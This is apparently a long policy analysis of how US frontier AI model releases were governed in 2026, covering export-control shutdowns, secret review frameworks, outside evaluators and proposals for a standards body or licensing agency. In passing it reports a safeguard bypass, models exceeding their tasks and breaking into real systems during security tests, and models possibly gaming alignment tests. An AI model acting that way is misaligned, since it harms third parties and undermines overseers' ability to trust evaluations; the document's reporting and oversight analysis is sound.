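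Anthropic replied that the bypass added no danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. This marginal-risk argument is good if officials were worried about those particular flaws, but weaker if they took the bypass as a sign that people would soon find worse ones. Outsiders can't tell which concern officials had, because almost everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic.

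Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing.

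Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It is still unclear whether approval depended on the classifier, the promises or both. Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the old safeguards can't have failed a general test of strength, and the government must have wanted something more specific.

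### GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 customers

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

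OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to launch with only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged the model to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and below the Critical level in its *Preparedness Framework*. It complied with the request on June 26 but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

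| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unpublished; apparently concerned a bypass of the safeguards | Unpublished; reportedly "Mythos-like" ability |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with the commerce secretary involved |
| Method | Legal order, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Evidence | Report by Amazon researchers | Previews and government testing, with no published results |
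| Changes before full release | New classifier and promises of cooperation | More testing; no known change to the model |
| Delay | 19 days | 12 days |

A single rule could explain both decisions, for example that a model with this much hacking ability needs safeguards that satisfy every agency involved. But neither company could have looked up such a rule, and officials made both decisions before finishing the framework that the June order called for.

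### Who can test a model and who can block it

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it examined Fable 5's safeguards. The NSA knows more about foreign attackers and leads the classified testing. Neither has the power to block a release.

The power used in June belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Like CAISI, the bureau is part of the Commerce Department, so the department has both testing expertise and legal power, but in separate offices. No published rule requires the bureau to ask for CAISI's findings or follow them. The White House offices that approached OpenAI coordinate policy, and they relied on a request.

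The bureau's power isn't well suited to this use. Export rules can restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, but someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that those answers don't exist until the user asks for them, and that the bureau has said potential access of this kind isn't a "release". The bureau could in theory have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025. Export controls also distinguish people by nationality, but an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one.

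Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no basis in statute. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that violations carry criminal penalties. A lawsuit could also have kept the models offline for longer than 19 days.

### A license in all but name

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Its open questions include which models the system covers, who may read the framework, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the progressive Center for American Progress. It argued that no single step created a licensing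 regime, but that the steps together let the president determine the standard, the early users and the release date. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

The label fits both cases. OpenAI waited for permission that no law required it to get. Anthropic had needed an actual license to serve foreign users, and Lutnick wrote to the company on June 30 that a license was "no longer required", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The June order's disclaimer doesn't change this, because it limits only the order's own review provisions, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

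A normal licensing system, though, gives applicants a written standard, a deadline and some way to appeal. These companies had none of the three.

Officials finished the framework around the beginning of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that the National Cyber Director's office had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. The three leading developers may therefore have helped write rules that their smaller competitors can't read.

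The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government said that releasing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security".

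An index sent with the letter lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes it:

- One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority.
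- The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early. They run from June 25 to September 17.

The dates suggest that officials began approving early users five weeks before they finished the framework and continued after GPT-5.6 was released. The dates don't show whether any later model had to wait for permission.

### The argument over discretion

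Officials with discretion can act quickly. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas an agency writing a regulation normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. If the Amazon technique had let attackers shut down a power grid, few people would have wanted to wait for that process.

There are also reasons to keep the criteria secret. Attackers would learn from a published hacking test which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Criteria also go out of date quickly, as Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark showed. Some outside analysts see value in the framework the government is building. The America First Policy Institute expects it to give officials earlier knowledge of what models can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern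 Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark as its foundation.

Companies can't prepare for a criterion they haven't seen. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch, and the government still shut the model down. Anthropic also had little chance to appeal. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so Anthropic negotiated with the same department that had issued the directive.

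The most serious objection is that outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June directive was part of this feud. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against that, since they suggest officials were reacting to hacking ability regardless of who built the model. OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a legal order, but that may be because Fable 5 was already public. With a published criterion, anyone could check whether the government had treated the two companies alike.

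Discretion also gives officials leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls releases can extract concessions from developers, including over what their models say. Nothing published shows that this has happened. But Anthropic promised staff and computing power while it was trying to get its models back, which shows how hard it would be to tell a safety condition from a favor.

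The arguments for secrecy are mainly about the test and don't justify hiding everything else. In the water-utility example, the government could keep the simulated network secret and still publish the limit of 0.1 extra attacks a year, the burden of proof, the deciding official's name and a deadline. Even the June order classifies only the testing process and its threshold, not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, Semafor reported.

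Secret criteria can still be set in advance. If the framework of July 31 states what a model must do to pass, a judge or an inspector general with a security clearance could later compare the government's decisions with it. Nobody can do that for the June decisions unless officials wrote down a standard at the time. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each proposed replacing the arrangement with a more formal one.

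### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

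1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

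The accord covers more dangers than the June order, which concerns only hacking. It also gives directors a duty to follow up on problems. But it is voluntary and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text mentions that laws might eventually follow.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Three months earlier, the Trump administration had refused to accept Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. Under the accord, the administration relies on companies' own judgement for most dangers but keeps its unpublished framework for hacking.

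The water-utility developer could satisfy all four layers whether it set its cut-off at 10% of runs or at 50%. Its staff would run the test, the internal team would confirm that they had run it properly, and the board committee would read the results. The outside auditor might think 50% was reckless, but under the accord the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work.

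## Outside evaluators: judging against criteria they did not set

The White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator at every company that signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let several evaluators work inside their offices, on terms each company negotiated separately.

### Writing, measuring and vetoing

At a checkpoint, an outsider could write the pass criteria, measure a model against them, or veto a model that fails. Suppose an outside evaluator runs the water-utility developer's test and the model succeeds in 12 runs out of 100, above the cut-off of 10, so it fails the checkpoint. The evaluator can report that result, but the developer can still raise the cut-off to 15 if the evaluator doesn't control the criteria, or release the model anyway if the evaluator has no veto.

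Other fields divide these jobs differently. The FDA helps write a drug trial's criteria and can veto the drug, but leaves most of the measuring to the sponsor's doctors. The Pentagon's testing office oversees the measuring but has no veto.

Outside evaluators of frontier AI mostly measure models and don't set the pass criteria. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR often chooses how to examine a company's claims, which gives it some influence over the test, but the companies still write the thresholds and decide what to do about the results.

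### Agreeing with Anthropic but not with its evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It based this on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model in every situation is "very unlikely". It also claimed that Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave.

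In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

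A verdict that relies on limited abilities can go out of date with the next model. By November Anthropic had one, Claude Mythos 5.2.

Whether Anthropic passed depends on who has to prove what, as with the water developer's 8 successes in 100 runs. Anthropic passed if the models only had to be probably safe, but failed if its report had to rule out serious misalignment. Its policy doesn't specify how much evidence an outside reviewer must accept as sufficient.

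In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

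An unfavorable verdict in October would have had no automatic effect; Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer would have had to decide whether to act on it. The review appeared two months after Anthropic's report and covered models already in use. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

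### Measuring a speed-up without a pass mark

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

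The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

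*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was then confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8.

This matters because Anthropic's research threshold also involves a doubling of progress. METR's estimate looks as though it should settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, but the threshold leaves too much open:

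- METR used a later baseline than the 2018–2024 pace in Anthropic's February definition. If progress was already faster by then, the same recent rate is a larger multiple of Anthropic's baseline.
- A single higher rate can't show whether research has begun to speed itself up, which is what Anthropic's July revision looks for.
- The confidence interval includes 2. If Anthropic had to show that progress had not doubled, it would fail. If METR had to show that it had, Anthropic would pass.

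In a companion review of the August risk report, METR could therefore say only that a crossing was plausible, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low.

METR deserves credit for reporting the whole range of results, since picking a single number from it could have put Anthropic either above or below the threshold.

Only Anthropic can declare that it has met the threshold. METR's findings may have influenced the company's decision to do so later in November, but they didn't require it.

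### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

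That is a sensible reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, which would add to the problem METR was studying. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list much of what it couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organizations can check.

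Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, although it had a veto, but it cut most of the best evidence from the November assessment, over which it apparently had no veto. This is probably because METR was criticizing a document Anthropic had written in October, but using commercially valuable data in November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with four companies, also had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. As evaluators see more of a developer's most sensitive work, they will probably have to ask the public to take more of their findings on trust.

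### Who controls the evaluators

On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited publishing rights.

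OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
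- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that the company declined.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Government institutes |
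|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing and equipment | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The government, but the developer has to agree to the tests |
| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Terms apparently unpublished |
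| Who can end it? | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots expire, and OpenAI must agree to any further work | The developer can stop volunteering |

Some of OpenAI's restrictions could hide important findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team deleted a test after a model failed it. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. However, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

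Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about such models, so the public won't learn what it finds about internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than suppressing them, because the board can reverse a release decision.

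Researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of OpenAI's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but describes the pilot as a first step and expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right matters most when the evaluator has no power over the decision, because it lets readers discount a favorable finding if the company refused to provide important evidence.

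Government institutes don't rely on developers for their budgets. In August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model had gone beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as was its normal practice then, so the report was also embarrassing for the institute. Publishing it is good evidence of independence. But the institute, like CAISI in the United States, can't block a release.

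### What an audit could promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more regular system, in which private auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. It covers internal use, security and how the company makes decisions, as well as released models. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

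- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and has them look at risks across the whole company, with less reliance on its statements.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still less for granted. It isn't yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

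Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. METR's October review seems closer to AAL-1 because it relied on Anthropic's own report. The November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and internal data, though Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

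Even at a high assurance level such as AAL-4, an auditor could be checking a model against a very loose cut-off. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking that auditors be able to define their own metrics and criteria, in addition to checking companies against the companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would then help write the criteria, which would make prespecification as important for them as it is for drug sponsors.

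The proposal also includes protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit, a problem familiar from credit-rating agencies.

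Current arrangements include parts of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers for any outside review that company policy requires. But developers still choose most of their evaluators and negotiate separate terms with each.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. This rule would have helped readers of the October review, because METR's agreement that the risk was low would have lapsed once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

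The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work and influence if it were adopted. That is a reason to examine closely who would oversee the auditors. The proposal suggests a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Scarce expertise and borrowed access

Few outsiders can evaluate frontier models well, so the same organizations keep getting the work. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Several apparently separate checks may therefore miss the same problems that METR misses.

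In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

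The last point is the hardest to answer. METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, since it rejected Anthropic's argument in May, criticized it again in October, and still got more access. But it accepted the company's overall conclusion each time. Nobody has seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called a profitable model too dangerous to use. Applying accountants' rules immediately could also exclude many of the people able to do the work. It would make sense to apply them first to anyone with a veto, and more flexibly to people who only measure, provided other experts can check the measurements. Anthropic's redactions in November made such checks much harder.

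Even evaluators without authority can improve what a company knows about itself. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). All four incidents occurred in tests that were built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners and were mistakenly connected to the internet, so evaluators' own work needs checking too.

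Giving evaluators access doesn't oblige a company to fix what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testing also needs measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to correct failures. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. That requirement could stop a developer from ending evaluators' access after a bad report, but someone would still have to define what counts as a bad result.

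In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can do this well yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A model may also score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring abilities is getting harder too.

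These are good reasons to expect early criteria to need revision, but evaluators can still write the criteria down. Before its next study of Anthropic, METR could publish the index and baseline it will use and the estimate that would lead it to conclude that research has doubled in speed. It would need no new legal power. If the method proved wrong, METR could explain the change alongside the original result.

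## Proposals for a standards body or a licensing agency

METR could publish which result it would count as a failure, but no developer would have to stop because of it. In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each proposed an institution with more power than METR. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum.

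### Hassabis: a body that writes its own tests

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The body would pick a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would then give the body access to the model for up to 30 days before release.

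The body would write and run the tests, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Staff would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. They would consult developers at first, but later write their own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Developers would pay most of the cost. Hassabis wants most board members to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

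Review would be voluntary to begin with, so the body couldn't block anything. Once its process proved "effective and robust", passing could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. This step is a checkpoint too, and Hassabis gives it no pass criteria. He doesn't specify what evidence would show that the process works or who would judge it, and any company on the board would have a reason to find that it wasn't ready. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory review, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*

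### Amodei: an agency that acts on other people's findings

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and calls for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules.

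Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes this as an agency that could block a model from its first day. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It presents the power to block as something lawmakers could design in several ways, perhaps after starting with a lighter system. In one version the agency would have to sue the developer. In another, it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could step in only if:

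- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a "significant risk" of catastrophe.

The FAA sets its own numerical limit on catastrophic failures, but under Anthropic's framework, nobody in government would have to define a "significant" risk numerically. If the water-utility model succeeded in 12 runs out of 100, an evaluator who tolerated one extra attack a decade would probably report a significant risk, while one who tolerated an extra attack every year might not. An agency that wasn't allowed to make its own judgment would have to accept either answer. Anthropic proposes these restrictions to prevent arbitrary or political decisions, and the unexplained shutdown of its models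 in June shows why that matters. But an agency could also be bound by a numerical limit that it set and published itself.

In November Amodei outlined legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training as well as releases. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if everything else happened instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Checking that a company has waited long enough is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though somebody still has to decide which models count as much stronger.

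### Altman: a forum that controls access

Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times* in early July. AI executives had already discussed the idea with heads of government at the G7 summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He wants it to set standards, analyze models' abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward for compliance.

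That gives the forum leverage over a country that needs American models, but much less over one that can build its own. It would restrain OpenAI only if the members were willing to close their markets to an American company. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends that governments and civil society also help set the standards. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers think the forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they want a global agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*).

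In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). As a literal pass criterion, this would stop every frontier model, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. He also called for global standards, but governments do not appear to have created a forum to set them.

| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | Who can block |
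|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass before US release |
| Amodei's agency | Congress names the dangers; developers and evaluators judge how much risk is too much | Outside evaluators or the agency | The agency, possibly only through a court |
| Altman's forum | The forum | Independent experts | Members, by withholding models or markets |

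### How FINRA makes its rules

FINRA is a nonprofit, but brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join it, pay its fees and obey its rules. It can fine or suspend firms that don't. Its board includes industry governors and "public governors" from outside the industry, and the public governors must outnumber the industry ones. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and some seats are reserved for small firms.

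FINRA's board can't bring a major rule into force alone. It sends the text and its reasons to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC publishes both and invites comments. It normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or extend the review, and a contested rule can take about eight months. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend these within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

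This procedure is a strong defense against drift. California lets a developer loosen its cut-off the day before a release. If the cut-off were a FINRA-style rule, the standards body would have to publish the proposed change, justify it and wait for the SEC. Eight months is too long for tests that need replacing every quarter, so a standards body would probably have to use the full procedure for the tolerated risk and the burden of proof, and the quick one for updating its tests. The SEC would also need to hire people who understand AI, since its expertise is in markets.

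Kahn collects the main evidence on how well FINRA works, and most of it is unfavorable. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

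SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, and none of this evidence shows whether a government agency would have been tougher. The complaints are mostly about enforcement. A public majority on the board and SEC approval both help the body write better rules, but they do less to make staff apply those rules to a firm whose fees help pay their salaries. An AI standards body could have excellent criteria and still be weak at enforcing them against the developers that fund it.

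A standards body funded by AI developers would also depend on each funder more than FINRA does, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If six developers shared the cost equally, the body would lose a sixth of its budget when one left in anger.

### The version without a supervisor

In July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a FINRA-style body supervised by the SEC. The draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. OpenAI had confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are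 working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The companies hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. As of late September, they had not decided what enforcement powers it would have.

Without the SEC, this design keeps the industry funding that FINRA's critics object to but loses the main restraint on it. Developers wouldn't be legally required to join, and the body could loosen a criterion without a public authority's approval. Members could sign contracts that penalize anyone who releases a model that failed the criteria, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk antitrust suits. Courts have dismissed some antitrust suits in the securities industry because the SEC supervised the conduct.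 Even if Congress gave the new body the power to keep models off the market, a government agency would probably have to review its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

The argument for going ahead anyway is speed. Hassabis wanted the body set up within months, and one that starts privately could develop tests that a regulator could later adopt.

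Congress has moved more slowly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 23. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

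The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June framework for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress overrides state law first, developers could be free of state rules before anyone has decided what a model must do to pass.

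### When the rated company pays the rater

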